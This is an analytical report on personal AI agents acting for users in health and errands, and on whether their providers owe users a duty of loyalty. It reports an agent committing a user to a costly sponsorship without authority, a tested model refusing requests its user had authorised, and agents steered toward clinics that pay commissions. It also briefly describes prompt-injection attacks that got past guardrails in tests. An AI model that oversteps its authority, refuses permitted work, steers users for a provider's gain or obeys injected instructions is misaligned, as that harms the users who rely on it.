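# Personal AI agents as go-betweens for health, learning and daily life: what they promise and what they risk

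## What a personal agent is, how it works and what is promised of it

A personal agent, or concierge agent, is an AI system that holds one person's information and deals with outside services on that person's behalf. The information may include medical records, email, a calendar, payment details or a list of goals for the year. The services include clinics, schools, shops and offices that the person would otherwise have to call, write to or queue for. The company that builds and runs the agent is called the provider.

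Until 2026, personal agents mostly appealed to programmers. That July, OpenAI began letting adults across the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, which can send email, fill in forms, book travel and pay. *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (Oman Observer, 2026) described it as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Muse had reached the United Kingdom by 24 November, with support for local retailers and travel services.

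### Agents, chatbots and concierges

A search engine returns a list of pages and a chatbot writes an answer, but the person still has to act on them. An agent acts on the person's behalf. Delegation here means letting software decide or act, rather than asking it for information. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A wrong answer does harm only once somebody acts on it, and the person has a chance to doubt it first. An agent may have already sent the email or paid the clinic's deposit before the person has that chance.

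One product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT is a chatbot when it explains a cholesterol result, but OpenAI also gives the example of it using another connected app to send the user's running partner a training plan based on the user's health data, which makes it a modest agent.

A "concierge" agent is more comparable to concierge medicine than to a hotel concierge. Harvard Medical School describes concierge practices that offer same-day or next-day appointments, home visits and often round-the-clock contact by phone and email. Membership costs from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars a year. The combined number of US concierge and direct primary care practices grew by 83 percent between 2018 and 2023. Direct primary care is a cheaper model in which patients pay the practice without going through insurance. The concierge fee buys a doctor with few patients, which necessarily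 limits how many people can have one. A doctor who moves to a concierge practice leaves behind most patients who cannot pay, and the researchers worry about shortages for patients outside these practices.

Only the cost of computing limits how much attention software can give patients. An August 2026 opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *Want concierge medicine?*, argues that AI can deliver what concierge patients pay for: someone who knows them, sees them promptly and has time to think about their test results. An agent could plausibly supply the knowledge of the patient and the time to think, but a prompt visit still requires a clinic with a free slot.

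### The working parts

A personal agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and has been trained further to follow instructions. On its own, the model produces only text. Other software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. That software gives the model the user's goal, the relevant facts and a list of tools. The model writes out a next step, such as a calendar search with the dates filled in. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model writes the next one, until the task is finished or the user has to step in.

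The quality of the model limits how well an agent can work, and providers do not give every user the same model. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that, at the July launch, free accounts used GPT-5.5 Instant and paid accounts used GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model for health questions. Muse first ran on Meta's own model, Muse Spark. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, which mainly allow heavier use.

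A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the provider gives the agent a memory by storing notes and feeding them back in later. Muse can pick up a friend's dietary restriction from a single mention and apply it weeks later to a dinner invitation, and the user can tell it to forget. OpenAI says ChatGPT may form memories from conversations about health but not directly from connected records. This restriction probably limits less than it seems to, since people connect their records in order to talk about them. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has already entered a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation.

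OpenAI's first version of ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, kept health in a separate space inside ChatGPT and drew medical records through b.well, a company connected to American healthcare providers. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* also listed Apple Health, Function and MyFitnessPal among the apps a user could add. At first, only people from a waitlist had access. More than 70 percent of their health conversations took place outside the separate space, because health questions come up during other activities, such as planning dinner. The July version therefore lets ChatGPT use the records in any conversation, if the user permits it.

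Muse gets medical records by another route, a connector that the health data company HealthEx built on a federal framework for exchanging records. According to *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Pennic, 2026), the user proves who they are, the system finds their records at participating hospitals, clinics and laboratories, and the user picks which health systems and visits Muse may see. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) pointed out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law that binds hospitals and insurers, does not cover consumer health apps. The main protection for the copy in the app is therefore the provider's own promises. OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that use them, for model training or ad targeting. Meta promises to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems, but it may train its models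 on those conversations unless the user opts out.

To act, an agent needs tools. Some are direct software connections to other services. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* lists Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health for Meta's agent, Muse. The technology site tbreak reports that when a service offers no such connection, Muse opens a browser and uses the site as a person would, with login details the user supplies. Muse does this work on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that serves one user and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that passwords sit in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For payment, a service called Link generates a single-use card number.

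Permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools. A Muse user can let the agent read email without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses connected health data. The user can answer "once" or "always", and choosing "always" stops it from asking again.

Finally, the agent has to ask the user before it takes certain actions. Meta's Muse must get approval before it sends an email or buys something. A separate program, Sentinel, also checks everything Muse sends to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow what it checks, block it or refer it to the user. The user can also read a log of what Muse has done and plans to do. OpenAI's rule is looser, since ChatGPT may ask for confirmation for "some sensitive actions". Extra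 checks compare any sharing of health data with what the user asked for.

Both designs depend on users reading what they approve. Meta's executives told Axios that people who face too many requests start approving by reflex, which is why Muse lets through low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Techlicious cites Anthropic, another AI company, as saying that users of its coding tool approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic took this as a sign of "approval fatigue", though the figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Sentinel guards against a different danger, prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that such attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

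### An abnormal blood test

Suppose a 61-year-old woman gets the results of a routine blood test on a Friday evening. Her haemoglobin is low, and so is her ferritin, a measure of stored iron. Doctors who see this in someone her age usually want to rule out slow bleeding in the gut, which can have a cause as minor as a painkiller or as serious as bowel cancer. She asks her agent to deal with the results.

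The errand combines functions that OpenAI, Meta and HealthEx describe separately. The HealthEx connector for Muse comes closest to covering all of them, but Pennic lists its actions as reminders, follow-up tasks and draft messages to a doctor, and does not mention booking or paying.

The agent starts by reading her record. If it includes earlier results, the agent can see whether her haemoglobin has been falling for two years or dropped last month. But connected records may be incomplete or out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a medicine that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. In her case, a missing medicine would matter more, because the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket, a common cause of such bleeding, is probably not in any record. What the agent sees depends on what the hospitals share, on the company that fetches the data, and on whether she left out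 a clinic she wanted to keep private.

Next the agent explains the result. The most serious error would be under-triage, or judging a case less urgent than it is. "Eat more iron and test again in three months" might be fine for many women of 25 but could be dangerous for her. The opposite mistake would give her a sleepless weekend. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI's executives stress that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Yet nobody can explain this result usefully without saying how much it matters, which is most of what she wants to know. The provider has the most influence over the explanation, since it decides in training how cautious the model should be. Physicians also influence it at OpenAI, where they write the scoring guides for the models' health tests. If the agent searches the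 web, sellers of iron supplements influence the explanation too.

Then the agent picks a specialist. It might choose a haematologist when she needs a gastroenterologist, or rely on an old directory and find one who no longer takes her insurance. Outsiders have more to gain from influencing this step than any other, because a clinic would pay well to be recommended. A paid listing in search results at least appears next to its competitors, whereas an agent may suggest only one name. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company is exploring commerce as a further source of revenue.

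The agent then books the visit, through a direct connection or the clinic's website. It can book the wrong type of visit, miss the need for a referral, or leave an allergy off a form. The clinic may also block it. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of the hospital group Emory Healthcare, says health systems will have to either block patients' agents or build their own. A hospital's own agent would presumably offer that hospital's doctors. The restaurant booking service Resy has already said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

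The clinic requires a deposit, so the agent pays with a one-time card number, which keeps her real card out of the hands of a careless or fraudulent merchant. It doesn't protect her from a bad decision to pay, such as paying a fee her insurer would have covered or sending a deposit to a convincing imitation of the clinic's site. Muse's purchases through Link also come with protection, but the cover Meta describes is for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns, so it is better suited to goods than to a consultation. The designer of the checkout page has influence at this point, as does the payment company, whose rules determine what she can get back.

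The case for an agent looks strongest in follow-up care. Priyanka Agarwal, a former internist who co-founded HealthEx, says that much of what goes missing in medicine is routine, such as a follow-up that a doctor asked for and nobody scheduled. The connector lets Muse search doctors' notes, discharge summaries and medication orders for such omissions, and Muse must show the user its plan before it acts. But failures are hard to notice, because a reminder that never arrives looks the same as having nothing due. If the specialist changes the plan aloud without writing it down, the agent will keep following the old one. The specialist's notes influence follow-up, and so does the provider, through the suggestions its agent makes unprompted.

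At each step, the agent assumes the previous one was right. If it misses the ibuprofen and attributes the result to diet, it may never get as far as choosing a specialist. Muse asks for approval before it sends or buys anything, and ChatGPT asks before it opens the records, but neither asks for approval of the judgement that could hurt this patient most, which is how worried to be.

### The vision

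The idea is much older than today's language models. About 25 years ago, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, proposed a personal health assistant as a "grand challenge" for his field. It would have access to a patient's records and sensor readings, give advice, deal with clinicians and perhaps release a drug into the bloodstream. It would be available to everyone, including farmers in low-income African countries.

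In *Vision*, a January 2025 blog post, Reiter rated this above software that helps doctors make decisions, which is what people usually expect from medical AI. He welcomed better clinical decisions but argued that the large gains in health lie in prevention, managing chronic illness at home and reaching poor communities, all of which happen mostly without a doctor in the room. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, because people would have to keep using an assistant for years or decades, and digital health tools almost always lose their users over time.

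Reiter (2026) took stock again in April 2026 in *Achieving my vision of personal AI health assistants*. He says language models have made good progress on accuracy, but he is less impressed by how they adapt to the individual user. ChatGPT used to tell him to talk to his insurance provider, even though he was in Britain. More recently, it gave him an account of English abortion law that was accurate but misleading, because it left out that the law was about to change. He doubts that anyone would yet accept an internet-based model running an insulin pump. He also wants assistants that work on cheap phones with patchy internet, and randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance, to show that patients end up healthier. He thinks enough research could solve the technical problems by 2030. Getting hospitals to connect their systems may be harder, since that depends on the people who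 run them.

Reiter's most telling case is from Rwanda, where the company Babylon launched a health app about ten years ago that millions of people used. Babylon planned for AI to bring medical expertise to remote areas, but over the years the app became a way of reaching human health workers. Reiter suggests this may be because they could arrange medicines, tests and nursing. The case involves only one country and an older generation of AI, but it is a reason not to expect much from medical advice without a clinic to provide care. It is also the best argument for agents that can act as well as advise.

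Fidji Simo wrote *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (Simo, 2025) in July 2025, weeks before she took charge of OpenAI's consumer products. She observes that the wealthy have always saved time by paying for assistants, tutors, chefs and household staff, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on chores and errands. Simo had run Instacart, which turned paid grocery shopping from a luxury into a routine, and she expects AI agents to do the same for planning, researching and scheduling. She also envisions everyone having a tutor on every subject and a coach in their pocket.

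Simo's example in health is her own chronic illness. She had some of the best doctors in the world but still had to carry information between specialists who did not talk to each other, so she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics. Few people could do that, and she says that with AI they will not need to. Her story also supports a slightly different argument, that an agent with access to all the records might connect a patient's doctors for rich and poor alike, which even her money had not bought. Simo also allows that AI could instead concentrate wealth and power in the hands of people who already have them, as each big shift in technology can.

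Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the broadest version of this promise in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, four weeks before the launch of Muse. He says everyone will have an agent that works "24/7" on their health, finances, career, relationships and home. They will also have a tutor with "a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience", the kind of extra help that today goes to children whose parents can pay. His own agent tracks his sleep and comments on his training, and at weekends it plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Zuckerberg also presents this as a safety measure, arguing that spreading powerful AI widely keeps power in balance.

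Zuckerberg promised that people could trust an agent with everything because nobody else would be able to see their information, as with encrypted messages on WhatsApp. Muse did not work that way at launch, but Meta said a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds would follow later in 2026.

Simo and Zuckerberg were each writing for a company that sells these agents, and their evidence that agents improve people's lives comes largely from their own lives. Reiter also has a stake, because he has spent much of his career on the idea, but he at least names the trials that could prove him wrong.

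How much of the promise comes true depends on who gets a capable agent and whether clinics, schools and shops will deal with it. It also depends on whether the agent's medical help and teaching are good enough to leave people healthier and better taught, and whether people who hand over their errands and decisions become less able, or less willing, to manage without it. Finally, it depends on who gets their way when the user, the provider and the services want different things.

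## Theory: whom does the agent serve?

Someone who acts on another person's behalf usually knows more about the job than that person does, and may gain from doing it badly. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the person who wants something done and the agent is whoever does it. Riedl and Desai (2025) give a simple example in *AI Agents and the Law*. You tell someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. They find the widgets for $9,000, bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference. Nothing looks wrong to you, because you got your widgets at the price you agreed to.

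The usual remedies are to tie agents' pay to the principal's gains, monitor them, and punish them when they cheat. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) warns that these may not work on AI agents, whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Software also has no salary to lose, so the incentives that matter are those of the company that trains and runs it.

### Three masters

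A personal agent serves at least three parties. The user gives it a goal. The provider trains the model, writes its standing instructions and needs income. The services it deals with want customers, and some will pay to get them. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also reflect. *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that agency law, the rules about people who act for others, lacks adequate tools for such hidden parties and should be adapted rather than abandoned.

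A provider can influence an agent with a few lines of text. Companies that deploy a language model usually add a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user doesn't see. Riedl and Desai point to OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, under which a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. They imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The shopper stays within budget and never learns of the lower price.

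An agent can act against its user's interests even if nobody instructs it to. If a company trains a model on how long people stay or how often they come back, the model will tend to produce whatever keeps people using it.

### Two clinics

Take the woman with low haemoglobin again, at the point where her agent chooses a clinic. Clinic A is worth 10 to her, counting the quality of care, the wait and the cost, and it pays no commission. Clinic B is worth 8 to her and pays the provider 3. Suppose the agent gives a weight *w* to the provider's income and the remaining 1 − *w* to her benefit, and picks the clinic with the higher score:

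- Clinic A scores 10 × (1 − *w*).
- Clinic B scores 8 × (1 − *w*) + 3 × *w*, which comes to 8 − 5*w*.

The clinics score equally when *w* is 0.4, and the agent picks B when *w* is higher. At 0.2, clinic A scores 8 and B scores 7. At 0.5, where the agent gives equal weight to her benefit and the provider's income, A scores 5 and B scores 5.5.

The tipping point is her loss divided by the sum of her loss and the commission, here 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A commission of 18 would lower it to 0.1. It also falls when the clinics are closer in quality. If B were worth 9.9 to her and the commission were still 3, it would be about 0.03. A slightly biased agent would therefore choose wrongly mostly when the options are close in quality. Each user would lose little in these cases, but the provider could collect commissions from many users.

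She can't easily solve this by paying the provider herself. Even if she knew everything, she would pay at most 2 to be sent to A, and the provider would give up 3 by sending her there. Clinic A could also start paying, and with *w* at 0.5, any commission above 1 would be enough to have her sent there. She would get the better clinic, but A would be paying for a patient it should have had anyway, and would presumably add the commission to somebody's bill.

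In practice she doesn't know everything. She goes to B, a decent clinic, and can't learn from the visit that A exists. The agent may have chosen B because A was full, because it misjudged A, or because of the commission. Going back wouldn't help, because she would learn only about B. She could search for herself, but she gave that work to the agent. Her agent knows a great deal about her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for agents whose recommended prices rise with the wealth they infer from what the user has told them.

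### What a duty of loyalty requires

The law has dealt with this problem before by treating doctors, lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, people who hold power over someone who must rely on them. Their duty of loyalty requires them to put that person's interests first and forbids them to use their position to enrich themselves without consent. A doctor who suggests a clinical trial should tell the patient about any financial stake in the drug. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. Courts can order a disloyal fiduciary to pay large sums.

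In the two-clinic model, then, *w* has to be zero, not just below 0.4. An agent with a weight of 0.2 sends the woman to clinic A and does her no harm, but a human agent who let a commission count at all would already be at fault. This strict rule has a practical advantage, because an investigator can look at the provider's contracts and instructions without having to prove that any particular patient would have been better off elsewhere.

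Two papers from 2026 set out how such a duty might apply to AI. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) observes that conversational systems seem attentive and understanding, that they give advice on almost any part of life, and that people tell them things they might otherwise tell only a doctor or lawyer. Erickson argues that a company that designs a system to seem like an adviser should take on an adviser's obligations.

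These obligations are to serve the user's best interest, to be open about conflicts of interest and to protect what the user confides. Erickson wants the system to state a conflict at the top of its message whenever a reasonable person would think the answer compromised. A platform funded by payday lenders, for example, would have to disclose that funding when someone asks about a small-business loan. If a conflict were serious enough, the system should decline to answer. It could ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation and let users choose disappearing conversations. It should also admit uncertainty and sometimes challenge the user, even if people then use it less.

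Much of this is sensible, but it is odd to base the duty on an adviser's manner. An agent with no name or personality that silently books clinic appointments could cheat its user just as badly as a friendly one.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, avoids this difficulty by starting from the provider's power. He sets three conditions. The provider has continuing control over things that matter to the user's welfare. The user can't protect herself against that control, because she has no access to the training data or the tests. She comes to rely on the provider as she tells the system more and adapts it to her needs.

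These conditions are not sufficient, because an employer has similar power over employees but is not their fiduciary. The relationship is fiduciary only if there is also an undertaking, which means that the provider has led the user to believe it will act in her interest and she reasonably relies on this. Lange argues that a product's design can amount to an undertaking even when the terms of service deny it. Companion systems are the clearest case, but he thinks a general assistant also qualifies if someone has used it for months and entrusted it with a lot of personal information. An agent with years of medical records would surely qualify too.

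The provider therefore has four duties to its users. Loyalty forbids it to put its own interests, or those of a paying clinic, above the user's. Care requires it to look for harm that no single user could notice, such as the agent habitually blaming low iron on diet in older patients. Candour requires it to tell users about important changes, explain the reasons and give them time to leave. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the system.

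The duty of care can conflict with privacy, because a provider that must look for harm has to monitor its users more closely. The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised would presumably make much of that monitoring impossible. Lange argues that a design legitimately reduces what the duty requires if the provider chose it to protect privacy, but breaches the duty if the provider chose it to avoid knowing about harm. Because the distinction depends on motive, he wants companies to document their reasons and let outsiders review them.

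Lange also borrows the rule that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, otherwise neutralise it so that it cannot affect the fiduciary's judgement, and stop the activity if that fails too. A provider can easily eliminate the conflict created by a clinic's commission by refusing the money. Engagement is much harder to deal with because a model trained to keep people engaged has the conflict built into its judgement, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, having outsiders review the training, and recording the grounds for decisions that affect users. He admits that these measures depend on engineers learning to disentangle engagement from the rest of what a model is trained to do.

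Disclosure alone would do little for the woman choosing a clinic. If the agent tells her that clinic B pays a commission, she has reason to be suspicious, but she still doesn't know about clinic A. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), also notes that a user may never see the options an agent passed over. It would require disclosure and also ban providers from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests. That is looser than Lange's standard, because a provider could argue that a loss of 2 in 10 is immaterial, and would certainly argue that a loss of 0.1 is.

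### Who pays for a mistake

A loyal agent can still book the wrong thing. Agency law deals with this by limiting a human agent's authority to what the principal gave, plus whatever the agent can reasonably take to be implied. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 the next morning. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 postal service is probably fine if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

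Software can't pay the $50, but Riedl and Desai are not very worried about this in ordinary shopping, because a bank can often reverse a payment and a seller's system will reject a buyer who lacks the credit. They are less sure about agents that make promises before any payment system is involved.

The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

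Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses this case to work out how courts might divide the blame. The law generally holds an employer responsible for an employee's wrongs because the employer controls how the work is done. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets only the goal and usually isn't responsible for the contractor's methods. Heyneman set only the goal, so Yao compares him to the contractor's client. Responsibility would then move to the company that let the agent negotiate without capping its spending or asking for confirmation. A user who knowingly let an agent spend money as it chose would share the blame.

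The organisers in Davos might disagree. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal who gives outsiders good reason to think an agent may sign a deal is bound by it, even if the agent had no actual permission. The doctrine exists so that people can safely do business with agents. Here it would protect the clinic or conference, whereas Yao's approach protects the user. If courts accept both, the natural result is that the user must pay the clinic or conference, and the agent's provider is liable to the user.

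The law has not settled any of this. A California statute, AB 316, stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself, but it does not divide responsibility between user and developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no legal regime yet divides responsibility across the whole chain of companies behind an agent. Yao's most useful suggestion may be that developers be required to keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals, and that a court could hold missing logs against them.

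### Which company owes the duty?

Erickson argues that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent, and Genasci Smith and colleagues agree. Erickson is responding to the objection that software cannot owe anybody loyalty because it isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment.

But several companies may be involved. When Muse reads a medical record and pays a deposit, HealthEx fetches the record, Meta runs the agent and Link issues the card number. Lange replies that each duty falls on whoever has control. Whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors for harm owes care, and companies that share control share the duties. This seems right as a principle, but a patient might still find it hard to work out which company to sue.

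Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges will create the duty on their own, because agency law requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent. They want Congress to impose it on developers and deployers, starting with health care and finance. They model their proposal on the US pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, since users rarely notice a breach and lose little from each one. They would also require companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

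The nearest thing to such a law is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner published as a draft in June and introduced on 21 July. The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense and requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. Yet the draft places them on the agent, which cannot owe legal duties. The provider has to take "reasonable measures", but for enforcement the draft attributes violations to it only when they form a "pattern or practice", so it might face no penalty for a single disloyal booking. The draft also covers only agents that deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, so an agent that dealt only with clinics would probably fall outside it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill is in committee and does not settle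 when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss from an error.

Providers could also accept the duty by contract. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, found no such promise in the consumer terms of the four leading AI products he surveyed. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise their customers could lose legal privilege. This is good evidence that some software companies can operate under such obligations. It also suggests that companies accept them when customers can insist on them, which individual patients can't.

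Some critics worry that the word "fiduciary" would give companies a respectable label and reduce the pressure on lawmakers to do anything stronger. Lange concedes the risk and offers his scheme as an addition to regulation and competition policy. The label would mean little without the last part of his rule, which requires a provider to stop an activity if it can't remove or neutralise the conflict of interest.

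### Safety rules and other people

An agent's loyalty to its user can cause problems for everyone else. An agent trying to get its user the earliest possible appointment might book five clinics and cancel four the day before. Riedl and Desai mention restaurant bots that reserve tables and resell them, which raises prices for diners and leaves restaurants with empty seats.

They answer that an agent should be loyal only within the law, and should disclose whom it represents so that a restaurant or clinic can decide whether to deal with it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal acts even on their user's orders. That rule covers fraud but not booking five appointments, which is generally legal. Disclosure helps more here, because a clinic that knew who was booking could charge for late cancellations. Lange leaves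 conflicts between users for later work, and none of these proposals explains how one provider should be loyal to two patients whose agents are trying to book the same slot.

Providers rank their own instructions above the user's partly to stop users from using an agent for dangerous purposes. But the same ranking lets a provider favour sellers who pay it, or impose its own values. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that passes over the cheapest record player in favour of one from a shop that opposes animal cruelty. The user pays more for a cause she may not share, even though the provider earns nothing from the choice.

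Lange gives the best answer here, based on the duty of good faith. Suppose a provider makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for people. It expects to lose business and announces the change in advance. Lange thinks this can still be a breach because users never agreed to let the provider improve them. Similarly, a trustee exceeds her authority if she chooses investments to suit her own ideology, even if she invests well. A provider may make changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, as long as that is the real reason. Changes based on its own view of what is good for users need stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

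This allows a provider to stop an agent from forging a prescription. It also gives the woman with low haemoglobin grounds to complain if an update overrides her settings and makes the agent lecture her about her diet. But good faith applies only after she has signed up, so a provider that builds the lecturing in from the start has not breached it.

### Too much deference, or too little

Even a loyal agent, with no commission and no hidden rules, has to decide how far to take its user at her word. Suppose she says she feels fine and tells it to book a repeat test in three months. If the agent agrees, a bleeding tumour may be left to grow, but if it books an urgent appointment against her wishes, it makes a decision that belongs to her.

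Training pushes models towards sycophancy, the habit of affirming what the user already thinks, because human raters tend to reward such answers. But an agent told to act as a fiduciary can become too cautious. Greenwood gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, a contract that spelled out its duties and tested it on 47 invented situations. It met the standard in 33 of the 40 consumer cases. One notable kind of failure was refusing a request that the user had authorised. The model is old and the test set is small, so the score is weak evidence about current agents, but the result shows how a duty to stay within its authority can stop an agent from acting when it should.

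The Senate draft has the same tension. An agent may not act in a way that causes reasonably foreseeable harm, and it may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The user cannot waive either rule. If the woman insists on waiting three months, the agent may break the first rule by booking the later test, but it breaks the second if it books the earlier one.

Erickson replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. It should warn people about tobacco or gambling without withholding information, and refuse only egregious acts. It should consider how severe and likely the harm is, how soon it would come, and whether it would fall on anyone else. Yao would have the agent describe any high-risk step and get clear approval before taking it. For the blood test, these views together suggest that the agent should tell her plainly that waiting could be dangerous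 and why, offer the earlier appointment, and then do what she decides.

That still assumes the agent knows what she wants. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) observes that people weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and often can't state the balance in advance. The agent has to guess, and a plausible wrong guess may be hard to tell from a choice that favours the provider. In the two-clinic model, an agent with *w* at zero will still choose B if it overrates B by more than 2.

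Goodman is right about a single booking, but across many thousands of bookings, honest mistakes should look different from steering for commission. Honest mistakes should favour clinics that pay no commission about as often as those that do. An auditor would need to know which clinics paid, which alternatives the agent had found, and whether the paying clinics were better or had more free appointments. The Senate draft would require records of the actions an agent takes for its user. An auditor could catch a provider that steered users for commission only if those records also included the clinics the agent rejected.

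## Theory: what changes when everyone has an agent, or only some do

An agent can act entirely in its user's interest and still leave someone else worse off. Two patients who ask their agents to explain a blood test can both get a good explanation, but when two patients want the last appointment on Monday, the one with the slower agent, or no agent, will probably miss out.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean differences in power and outcomes that arise because people have unequal access to agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. It argues that agents could widen existing gaps or narrow them.

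### How access can differ

To have an agent, a person must first live where a company offers one and the law allows it. They must also be able to afford it, speak a language it handles well and know how to give it a task. Some people don't want an agent, and they could miss out on just as much as those who can't get one.

Agents also differ in quality, which covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. Temperament matters because a pushy agent might negotiate well but handle complaints badly. Sharp and colleagues think reasoning and tools matter most for inequality, because they limit what an agent can do. Such gaps can exist within one product. In July, for example, paying ChatGPT users got a stronger model for health questions.

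The number of agents a person uses also matters. Somebody disputing a hospital bill could have one agent check the charges while others compare prices elsewhere and look for successful appeals. Several weaker agents sometimes outperform one stronger agent, although the gains shrink quickly if they all work the same way.

All of these differences matter more to people who depend more on their agents. A person with no doctor in the family and no money for a lawyer will probably rely more on an agent, so a weak model or a day's outage will hurt them more.

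Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents can compete directly with each other on their users' behalf. Rich people have long had staff to direct and to compete for them, so what agents change is the price of such help. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, share Simo's view that agents could extend it to ordinary users. Agents could therefore narrow the old gap between people with and without staff while opening a new one between people with and without good agents.

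Agents could also widen or narrow inequality in public services. Affluent people might use premium agents to get more out of hospitals and courts, and offices might redesign their services around agents, making them harder for everyone else to use. Or public agents might fill in forms and claim benefits that people didn't know they could get. Poorer people would gain most from this, because paperwork burdens them most. Several studies have found that AI helps less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues warn that this may not hold for agents that do the whole job, because the workers in those studies used AI as a tool.

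### A hundred appointments

Suppose a clinic releases 100 appointments online and 200 people want one. If nobody has an advantage, each has a 50 percent chance. If 40 of them have agents that book the moment the appointments appear, those 40 all get one, and the other 160 compete for the remaining 60, so their chance falls to 37.5 percent. The clinic sees as many patients as before, but the agents have moved 20 appointments from people without agents to people with them.

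More generally, if *n* people have agents and *n* is at most 100, everyone else's chance is (100 − *n*) / (200 − *n*). When *n* is above 100, some people with agents lose out to others with agents.

| People with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 150 | 67% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | – |

When all 200 people have equally fast agents, each has the same 50 percent chance as before but may now be paying for an agent. Still, nobody can sensibly opt out. The first person to get an agent raises their chance from 50 to 100 percent. Once 100 people have one, the next person to get one goes from no chance to 99 percent.

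Giving everyone an agent doesn't guarantee equality either, because in a race a tiny difference in quality can decide who gets a place. If all 200 people have an agent but 40 pay for a faster version, those 40 take 40 places and everyone else is back to a 37.5 percent chance.

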